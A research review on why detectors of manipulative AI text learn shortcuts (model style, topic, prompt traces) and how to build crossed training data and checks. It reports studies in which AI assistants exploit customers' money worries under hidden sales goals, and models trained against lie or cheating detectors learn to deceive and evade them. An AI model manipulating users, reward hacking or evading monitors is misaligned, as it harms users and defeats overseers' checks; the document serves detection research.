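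In another experiment, they trained one copy of a Qwen2.5 base model on responses written by Llama and another copy on responses written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Style could be passed on in the same way if researchers made a manipulative model by training an ordinary one on manipulative texts that a third model wrote. A detector trained to tell the manipulative model from the ordinary one could then learn the third model's style.

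#### What happens to a new model's text

A classifier that has learned to recognise particular models may make systematic errors on a new one. Sun and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and looked at where the classifier put its responses. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to GPT-4o. A detector that had learned to treat GPT-4o's style as the mark of manipulation might therefore flag most of what Grok wrote, harmless or not. If GPT-4o had been the "clean" model, the same detector might let Grok's manipulation through. (The classifier had to choose one of the models it knew, so some of these matches may be weak.)

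All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites several other studies that found stable fingerprints in models' text, so more than one experiment supports the finding.

### What a model writes when told to manipulate

A label based on the instruction given to a model is accurate only if the model followed that instruction. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had people read the models' output to check this. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B each to write both sides of conversations in which a chatbot steers a user towards a particular choice, such as paying for a faster airport security queue. They instructed the models to use one of seven manipulation tactics, to be persuasive, or to be helpful.

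| Instruction | Conversations in which annotators saw manipulation |
|---|---|
| Use a named manipulation tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

If the two classes were "told to manipulate" and "told to be helpful", the "manipulative" label would have a precision of 84%, compared with 30% in the example above. A researcher might well choose the persuasive conversations as the clean class instead, because their purpose is similar to that of the manipulative ones and the model wasn't told to manipulate, but three quarters of them would be mislabeled. If the clean class included both the persuasive and the helpful conversations, about a quarter of all the manipulative conversations would be labeled clean, judging by the number of annotations in each condition.

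Labels for specific tactics would be less reliable. Annotators recognised the requested tactic in 92% of the conversations meant to contain gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), but in only 61% of those meant to contain emotional blackmail. They also often saw tactics that nobody had requested. The annotators were an imperfect standard too. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative at all and only 0.17 on negging (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply).

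#### The trained detectors

Contro and colleagues trained their detectors on the annotators' judgements rather than on the instructions, which avoids the label error. Each detector predicted whether a conversation was manipulative in general and which of the seven tactics it contained.

| Detector | Average F1 | F1, manipulative in general |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted without examples | 62 | 91 |
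| BERT with a small recurrent network, trained | 61 | 81 |
| Longformer, trained | 52 | not reported |
| DeBERTa, trained | 48 | not reported |

Although the best trained detector matched Gemini on average, it scored 10 points lower on the general question. Its score of 81 is also unimpressive. If the annotators' rates apply to the published counts, about two thirds of the conversations were manipulative, so a program that flagged everything would score about 80. The 2025 abstract described the two detectors as comparable. The abstract of the 2026 workshop version, which appears on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, is a fairer summary because it ranks the large prompted models first.

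The trained detector also found either all of the tactics in a conversation or none more often than the annotators did. It may have learned something that conversations written under a manipulative instruction have in common, rather than the individual tactics. The experiment can't settle whether it did. It also can't show how the detectors would handle a new model, because text from all three models appears in every training and test set.

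#### When the topic gives away the instruction

Srivastav's group used the instruction as the label. They set up two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to show ten kinds of covert influence, each only on a chosen topic. For example, a model would promote Mercedes when asked about cars, or refuse harmless questions about pizza. The group gave one label to replies in which the setup had triggered the behaviour and another to ordinary replies.

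The labels were mostly right. Three annotators read 40 replies per category without seeing the labels, and their majority verdict agreed with the labels on 87.5% to 100% of the replies in each category. But classifiers trained on these labels did very badly when the same behaviour appeared on a different topic, such as promoting Lenovo in answers about laptops. F1 fell below 15 in several categories. The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that resembled those containing the behaviour.

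The most likely explanation for this failure is topic. Questions about cars were associated with manipulation in the training data, so a classifier could fit that data without learning to recognize covert advertising. This is the same problem as with "vaccines" and "syria", and Srivastav and colleagues likewise conclude that the predictions depended on the trigger. Neither wrong labels nor recognition of the model can explain most of the failure.

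#### When the detector finds the instruction

The most direct evidence of an instruction shortcut comes from research on lying. A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines probes trained on examples in which a system prompt told the model to lie. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway.

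The probe gave these correct answers the same scores as real lies. The paper concludes that the probe had detected the model's state under a deceptive prompt, whether or not a lie resulted. Such a probe would score very well if it were tested only on the instruction labels.

A detector given only the finished text has less information because it doesn't have the instruction. The reply can still reveal the instruction, as happened in an experiment with sales assistants.

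### Detectors tested on models absent from training

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat assistants that companies secretly instruct to promote something. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

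They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained detectors on the nine open ones. They used the six closed models, from the GPT and Gemini families, only for testing. One detector had to decide whether a reply that pushed the company's option exploited what the customer had disclosed. Two language models labelled each reply for this detector, and only the replies on which they agreed were used. Two people checked a sample of 300. Another detector had to decide whether the push came from an assistant with a sales goal, so its labels came directly from the assistant's instructions.

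The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the percent chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50.

| Test replies | Does the reply exploit the disclosure? | Did the assistant have a sales goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar models, open instruction | 88.6 | 94.9 |
| New models, open instruction | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Familiar models, instruction to hide the goal | 89.4 | 61.2 |
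| New models, instruction to hide the goal | 90.1 | 53.3 |

New models made little difference to either detector. But the detector trained on instructions failed when the instruction changed, even on models it had been trained on. It had learned the traces that one version of the instruction left in replies, and those traces disappeared when the instruction included writing like a neutral adviser. The instruction is the right label for the question this detector was meant to answer. But a detector that used the same label as a substitute for "manipulative" would have the same weakness, even though the exploitation remained just as detectable under the new instruction.

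Some of the traces are easy to see. When the instruction described the goal as company policy, between 11.4% and 29.2% of the Gemini models' replies described the option to the customer as company policy or as backed by management or the legal team. Hardly any replies did so under the other instructions. A detector can use such a phrase as it would use a footer naming whoever commissioned the text.

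#### Why this does not test the model shortcut

Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples from each model, so recognising a model could not help a detector. Their results show that detection can carry over to new models when the training data is balanced this way. They don't show what would happen if one model had supplied all the manipulative replies.

They also ran a stricter comparison between a detector trained without one family of open models and a detector trained on the same amount of data from all families. Leaving out the family lowered AUROC by only 1.4 points, from 68.7 to 67.3, but both detectors were weak because they had few training examples. Leaving out one type of vulnerability, such as financial strain, lowered AUROC by 11.0 points. In these tests, performance fell more on new ways of manipulating people than on new models.

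Deception probes have also passed tests on new models. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on one of three model families and tested them on another, with an AUROC between 87 and 98. Testing on a new model rules out the possibility that the probes were only detecting the old one. But the lies in this test all came from one role-play template, so the probes could have succeeded by detecting the shared instruction. The paper reports that the probes also worked on lies elicited in other ways, which makes this less likely, though its attempt to rule out differences in length as an explanation gave mixed results.

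Probes trained on one type of lie have often failed on others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99 on the type of lie used in training and 67 on new types. More training data sometimes worsened results on new types, which is consistent with the probe learning details of the training setup, possibly including the prompt that asked for the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that earlier probes had detected instead of lying, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was.

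None of these studies directly tests whether a manipulation detector learns to recognise the model. A direct test would train a detector on texts labelled according to which model wrote them, then test it on texts from new models that people had read and labelled. No published study seems to have done this, or to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' experiment with labels shuffled among models instead of outlets. The case for the shortcut therefore rests on the formula for the label and on how easily Sun's classifiers recognised models. This evidence is enough to expect the problem, but not to estimate its size. The evidence that detectors can learn the instruction is much stronger.

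### Where models differ from outlets

Researchers can make one model write both classes on the same topic. Jiang's group, for example, could put the same customer's question to the same model with and without a sales goal. Propaganda researchers can't get a neutral version of a freedomoutpost.com article from the outlet itself, so they have to look for comparable articles from other outlets, which are written in a different style. Researchers who label texts by model when they could have one model write both classes are accepting a problem that propaganda researchers had no easy way to avoid.

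Rating a model as a whole also makes less sense than rating an outlet, because a model's behaviour depends on who deploys it. Gemini 3.6 Flash pushed the company's option in 7.9% of replies when it had no sales goal and in 88.0% when it had one. Outlets also vary from article to article, but their customers don't set their editorial policy. If researchers label all of a model's text manipulative because of how one company's assistant behaved, most of those labels could be wrong for text the same model writes at another company.

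Models also change with each release, sometimes drastically. When given an open sales goal, GPT-4.1 mini pushed the company's option in 66.9% of replies, GPT-5.4 mini in 31.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 2.1%. These models aren't all in the same class, so newer training may not explain all of the difference. Labelling older versions manipulative and newer ones clean would fit this series fairly well, but not the three Gemini models, which all pushed the option in more than 86% of replies. The newest Gemini model was also clearly more likely than the other two to exploit distress or money worries when a customer mentioned them.

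Anyone planning to label text by model version would therefore need to measure both versions first. *CogManip* (2026) shows one way to do this. It ran 13 models, released between July 2023 and 2026, against the same simulated user and had GPT-4o judge the conversations. But once a judge has assessed each conversation, there is little reason to label them by version instead.

A model's style can change along with its behaviour, which makes models less stable than outlets. Detectors of AI-written text show the effect. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) tested one on two models that were new to it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and found that 25 sample texts from each substantially improved the results. All of these models' texts are AI-written, so wrong labels can't explain why the samples helped.

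A test on a model's next release is much more demanding than a test on an outlet's later articles. A manipulation detector that had learned to recognise the models in its training data, rather than manipulation, could fail as soon as a developer replaced one of them. Its users would notice only if someone read and labelled conversations from the new version.

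## Building data that separates manipulation from the model's identity

One AI model can write both manipulative and harmless text, so researchers can build a training set in which knowing which model wrote a text doesn't help predict its label. The table lists four steps for building such a set and six checks to run on a detector trained on it.

| Step | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Have every model write both classes on the same topics | Model text |
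| Vary the instructions | Model text |
| Have people label each conversation | News and model text |
| Rebalance the classes after labelling | Model text |
| Check 1: a word-count baseline | News and model text |
| Check 2: a classifier that names the model | News (naming outlets) and model text |
| Check 3: shuffled model labels | News; inferred for models |
| Check 4: a model family left out of training | News (leaving out outlets) and model text |
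| Check 5: accuracy within a single model | Model text |
| Check 6: ordinary conversations labelled by people | News, in part; inferred for models |

"Tested" means only that someone has used the step and published the results. No published study seems to have trained the same manipulation detector once on a balanced set of models and once on an unbalanced set, so the argument for the first step relies on arithmetic.

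### The crossed design

Suppose four models each write 500 manipulative and 500 plain conversations on the same topics. Someone who knows only which model wrote a conversation will be right half the time about whether it's manipulative. Now suppose that models A and B write 1,000 manipulative conversations each, and C and D write 1,000 plain ones each. The totals haven't changed, but knowing the model is now enough to be right every time.

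In general, the best accuracy anyone can get from the model's name alone is

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\max_y P(y \mid m)$$

where $P(m)$ is the share of conversations that model $m$ wrote and $P(y \mid m)$ is the share of those with label $y$. If A and B wrote 800 manipulative and 200 plain conversations each, and C and D did the reverse, it would be 80%.

Balancing each model separately isn't enough, as this smaller example shows:

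| | Questions about cars | Questions about pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 500 manipulative | 500 plain |
| Model B | 500 plain | 500 manipulative |

Half of each model's conversations and half of the conversations on each topic are manipulative, but the combination of model and topic determines every label. A neural detector can use this pattern, although a logistic regression that adds up separate evidence for the model and the topic can't. Each combination of model and topic therefore needs equal numbers of manipulative and non-manipulative conversations.

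In their study of sales assistants, Jiang and colleagues balanced every combination of model, scenario and customer disclosure, and a classifier that saw only the customer's message scored exactly 50%. They also kept each scenario entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for news, splitting a corpus by both outlet and date.

In one experiment, Jiang's group used the same reply under both labels. They kept replies that pushed the company's option but replaced the customer's sentence disclosing their situation with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". The same reply can exploit one of these customers and not the other. Two language models labelled the new pairs, and the researchers looked at the replies whose label had changed. A detector that read only the reply could only be right 50% of the time,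 because every reply appeared once under each label. A detector that also read the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time, which it couldn't have achieved just by recognising the model from the reply.

However, the judges found only 14.3% of the swapped pairs natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals. Accuracy on the natural swapped pairs was still 93.7%.

### Why people still have to read the conversations

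A crossed design has every model write text for each class, but the models may not write what the researchers asked for. Contro and colleagues found manipulation in only 84% of the conversations meant to contain a named tactic. If some models follow instructions better than others, knowing which model wrote a text will again help predict whether it is manipulative.

Suppose model A manipulates in 480 of the 500 conversations where it was told to, and in 120 of the 500 that were meant to be plain. Model D manipulates in 250 of the conversations where it was told to and in none of the plain ones. Once people have corrected the labels, 600 of A's 1,000 conversations are manipulative and 250 of D's. Guessing "manipulative" for every conversation from A and "plain" for every one from D is right 67.5% of the time, ten points more than always guessing "plain". To restore the balance, the researchers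 would have to keep only 250 conversations per class from each model, discarding half the data.

The losses can be much larger. The nine open models in Jiang's study wrote about 72,000 replies under an open sales instruction, but the balanced training set for detecting exploitation had only 5,252. (It also excluded replies that didn't push the company's option and those on which the judges disagreed.)

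The people who label the conversations shouldn't know which model wrote them, or under what instruction, because a model's reputation could influence them as an outlet's can. Jiang's two annotators worked this way. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 on whether a reply pushed an option and 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer's situation. On the 252 of 300 replies where the two annotators agreed, the language models' labels matched theirs 96% of the time, but the other 48 replies were probably harder to label.

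### What the instruction leaves behind

Having all four models write both manipulative and non-manipulative conversations keeps a detector from using the model's identity as a shortcut. But if every manipulative conversation came from an instruction to manipulate, the models may all adopt the same forced tone or repeat phrases from the prompt. A detector can then learn those traces instead of manipulation and still do well on every model.

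The best remedy is to take both manipulative and non-manipulative examples from models given the same instruction. Jiang's exploitation detector was trained on assistants that all had the same open sales goal. In the positive examples, the assistant exploited what the customer had disclosed, and in the negative ones it argued for the option in other ways. Traces of the instruction couldn't help the detector distinguish the two, which may be why it kept working when the instruction changed and the detector of sales goals did not. The setup in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) could also provide both kinds of example, because the model was offered three manipulation tactics at each turn and could use one or none. Someone would still have to check which turns used a tactic.

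When the classes need different instructions, it helps to use several. On new models that hid their sales goal, training Jiang's detector of sales goals on a mixture of four instructions raised its AUROC from 53.3 to 84.3, with no more training data. But the mixture included the instruction to hide the goal. When that instruction was left out, the detector did no better on hidden goals than one trained on the open instruction alone. Replacing it with two other ways of hiding the goal, writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts, gave an AUROC of 81.7. So the training instructions have to include something similar to what the detector will be used on.

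*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes a similar remedy for tone. Probes trained on ordinary text fell to chance on the largest model when it wrote in styles such as slang or verse. Probes also trained on four of the styles averaged an AUROC of about 98 on four others. But the labels came from the instruction, so the probes may just have become better at recognising an instruction to lie.

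Some of the data should also come from models that nobody told to manipulate. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared probes trained on instructed lies with probes trained on lies that Llama 3.1 70B told because the scenario gave it a reason to. For telling lies from honest answers, the transfer was good in both directions:

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
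|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93.4% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89.3% |
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98.0% |

Probes trained on instructed lies mostly missed spontaneous ones, recognising only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. These results come from one model. The labels for instructed lies came from the instruction, whereas a language model labelled the spontaneous answers by judging their content. Luikham suggests that this difference may explain part of the asymmetry.

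### The checks, in order

#### 1. A word-count baseline

Researchers can train one logistic regression on word n-grams from the model's text, another on the user's messages alone, and a third on length alone. The last two should score about 50% if the classes are balanced and don't differ in length. If they score much higher, the data needs fixing before anyone trains a larger detector.

A high score from word counts on the model's text is harder to interpret, because some manipulation does depend on particular words. The words with the largest weights usually show whether the classifier is relying on such words or on something unrelated to manipulation. In Jiang's study, word counts gave an AUROC of 84 to 87 for detecting a sales goal and only 67 to 70 for detecting exploitation. The sales-goal detector was also the one that later failed on a new instruction, so the high baseline was a useful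 warning.

Paraphrasing the test replies is a good follow-up. Jiang's group had another model rewrite them, once freely and once without giveaway phrases such as "given your" and "you mentioned". The exploitation detector's AUROC fell by 1.3 points on the free rewrites and 3.2 points on the others, so it wasn't just matching phrases. But paraphrasing leaves much of a model's style intact, so the detector may still have been recognizing the model.

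#### 2. A classifier that names the model

This classifier will probably identify the models very well, as Sun and colleagues found with ordinary responses. In a crossed design, that is a problem only if its guesses also predict the manipulation label. One way to test this is to replace each guess with the more common label for that model and measure how often that label is correct. The accuracy should be about 50%, and a result of 65% would mean that the labels are unbalanced for at least some models. If the classifier can't identify the models at all, a detector of the same type is unlikely to be relying on their identity.

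#### 3. Shuffled model labels

Zhou's group shuffled labels among outlets, and the same test should work with models. A researcher would give two of the four models one arbitrary label and the other two the opposite label, regardless of what their conversations contain, then retrain the detector. There are only three ways to divide four models into pairs, so it is easy to try them all.

As with outlets, a high score shows only what this type of detector can memorise. The test is therefore most useful for judging older datasets with model-derived labels. If a detector scores highly on such a dataset after the labels are shuffled, the published accuracy is poor evidence that manipulation is being detected.

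#### 4. A family left out

A classifier trained on three families of models can be tested on the fourth. The training data must exclude the whole fourth family, because its members may write alike. *LLMTrace* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives this reason for removing every size and variant of a model family. In its tests, leaving out a family lowered F1 by less than 1.5 points.

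The drop is hard to interpret without a second detector trained on the same amount of data from all the families. If both do badly, the cause is too little data. If only the first does badly, it relied on something specific to the families in its training data. A small drop is evidence that the detector will work on new models, but not that it will work on new topics or tactics, which may be harder. The performance of Jiang's detector fell far more on a new type of vulnerability than on a new family. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) likewise found that detectors of AI-written text generally did better with new models than with a new kind of text.

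#### 5. Accuracy within a single model

A detector that had learned only to recognise models would do no better than chance (an AUROC of about 50) on conversations from a single model, however well it did on the whole set. Jiang's exploitation detector scored between 85.3 and 93.6 within each of 14 models, five of which were not in its training data. This is some of the best evidence that a manipulation detector can work without recognising models.

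AUROC measures only ranking, so the false alarm rate needs checking too. A detector could rank model C's conversations perfectly but score them all so high that it flags most of the harmless ones.

It also helps to divide each model's conversations by whether the customer disclosed a vulnerability. On the open models, Jiang's detector missed 15 to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed one, depending on the model. When the customer had said the opposite, for instance that they felt calm, it missed 8 to 16%. The detector therefore missed a larger share of the replies likely to do the most harm. The researchers suggest that sentences that comfort an anxious customer and sentences that exploit the anxiety share many words.

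#### 6. Ordinary conversations labelled by people

The last test needs conversations that resemble those the detector will be used on, chosen without regard to how manipulative they look. The 300 dialogues that people labelled for *CogManip* weren't chosen this way. *CogManip* ranked the full set by how densely an automatic judge had found manipulation strategies in each dialogue, then selected the sample to cover different intensities and combinations of strategies. The sample therefore can't show how common manipulation is in the full set.

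Ordinary conversations matter because manipulation is rarer in them than in a balanced set. When Jiang's group used replies in their natural proportions, 9.1% were exploitative pushes. Their best detector found 67.1% of these, and 65.4% of its flags were right. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the other replies. If only 1% of conversations were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, only about 16% of its flags would be right.

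### What the procedure costs

Labelling is the largest expense. If two people spend five minutes on each of 4,000 conversations, they need about 670 hours.

Leaving out families also reduces the training data quickly. In Jiang's comparison, the detectors had fewer than 1,600 replies to learn from, which was too few for good results. Four families provide only four test results. If these had a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 8 points either way. A team with little data could leave out each family in turn to measure the drop, then train the final detector on all of them, but it would have no family left for testing the final version.

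Some models won't write both manipulative and plain replies, which is a more awkward problem. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never pushed the company's option. It produced only 20 replies that Jiang's group could use for the exploitation test, and they left it out of the results for individual models. Adding only its harmless replies to the training set would recreate the shortcut, because its style would always appear with the label "plain". It is better to keep such a model for testing, where its replies can at least be used to measure how often the detector raises false alarms. But the crossed training set will then contain only models that readily manipulate, and nobody will know how well the detector recognises manipulation by models that rarely do it.

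### When the model's identity is evidence

Using the model's identity to detect manipulation is sometimes legitimate. A regulator deciding which companion app to investigate first needs to judge the apps themselves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports rates of manipulative replies to goodbyes of 59.0% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai, which also help predict whether each app's next reply to a goodbye will be manipulative.

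Suppose a detector flags manipulative replies at ten times the rate it flags harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a flagged goodbye reply from PolyBuzz has a 94% chance of being manipulative, and one from Chai has a 61% chance, because manipulative goodbyes are more common on PolyBuzz. Someone deciding which replies to read first should use this difference. But each app's rate of manipulation should be measured and kept separate from the detector's score, so that an analyst can update it when the company changes its model and leave it out when deciding whether a particular reply was manipulative.

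A detector used to rank models by how often they manipulate must not rely on features that identify the model. Suppose A and B both manipulate in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and the detector finds 80 of the 100 in each case. If it also flags 2% of A's harmless conversations and 12% of B's, because B's style resembles that of a manipulative model in its training data, it flags 98 conversations from A and 188 from B. B then appears to manipulate almost twice as often. The outlet profiles on Tanbih had a similar weakness. Measuring the detector's false-alarm rate separately for each model would reveal the error, and so would having people read a random sample of conversations from both.

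### When the detector supplies the reward

A developer might also train a model by penalising replies that a detector flags. If the detector has partly learned to recognise a style, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its style. Suppose a detector adds 0.6 to a reply's score for the style of a known manipulative model and 0.3 for actual manipulation, and flags any score above 0.5. A manipulative reply in that style scores 0.9 and is flagged, but the same manipulation in a different style scores 0.3 and is not.

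| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.9 (flagged) | 0.3 (passes) |
| Harmless | 0.6 (flagged) | 0.0 (passes) |

The model benefits from changing its style, but not from dropping the manipulation while keeping the old style. If manipulation still earns it a reward in some other way, such as more sales or better user ratings, training will favour manipulation in a new style.

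No published study seems to have trained a model against a manipulation detector with model-derived labels, so this is an inference. Experiments with other detectors suggest that the risk is real but avoidable. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average reward for lying is

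$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is more than 1 only if $t$ is below one third. This makes even a mediocre detector look sufficient. But the model doesn't have to tell average lies, and if it finds a kind that the detector usually misses, $t$ for that kind may be close to zero. With a training method that let the model explore, some models ended up lying in more than 85% of answers while evading the detector. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A method that learned only from a fixed set of answers kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

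The pattern of a detector's errors may matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems whose scoring it could cheat. They penalised answers flagged as cheating by either a real detector or a simulated one that made mistakes at random. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate before training. A real detector's errors follow a pattern that the model can learn, unlike random errors. A detector that has learned the style of particular models also makes systematic errors, so its accuracy on a fixed test set could be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward.

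Their experiment with medical advice is closer to manipulation. The model earned a full reward for agreeing with a physician and half for agreeing with a patient who was wrong, and it learned to flatter. Penalising answers that a simple probe flagged as flattery made no difference. Lowering the probe's threshold, using easier questions, and discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them cut the flattery by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. A similar redesign with a more capable language model as judge worked equally well. Better probes helped much less in a third task, writing biographies without invented facts, so the remedy isn't dependable.

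Checking the trained model with a second automatic detector may not be enough. In the coding task, after a model learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in its training fell by 30 to 34%. People therefore need to read some of the trained model's conversations.

#### Reward models that already respond to style

Developers also train models with reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models favour the style of particular language models. It measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of a given language model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4, positive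 or negative. Part of the correlation could reflect quality, since some language models write better answers than others.

The same reward models favoured flattery. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, it preferred the wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. Removing a direction didn't work for flattery, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. They consider sensitivity to style similarly difficult to correct.

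*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure to those that remain. It cites work in which balancing the data by length more than doubled the error rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. If a developer made a manipulation detector insensitive to model style, for example by adversarial training, the trained model could likewise learn to exploit length or tone instead.
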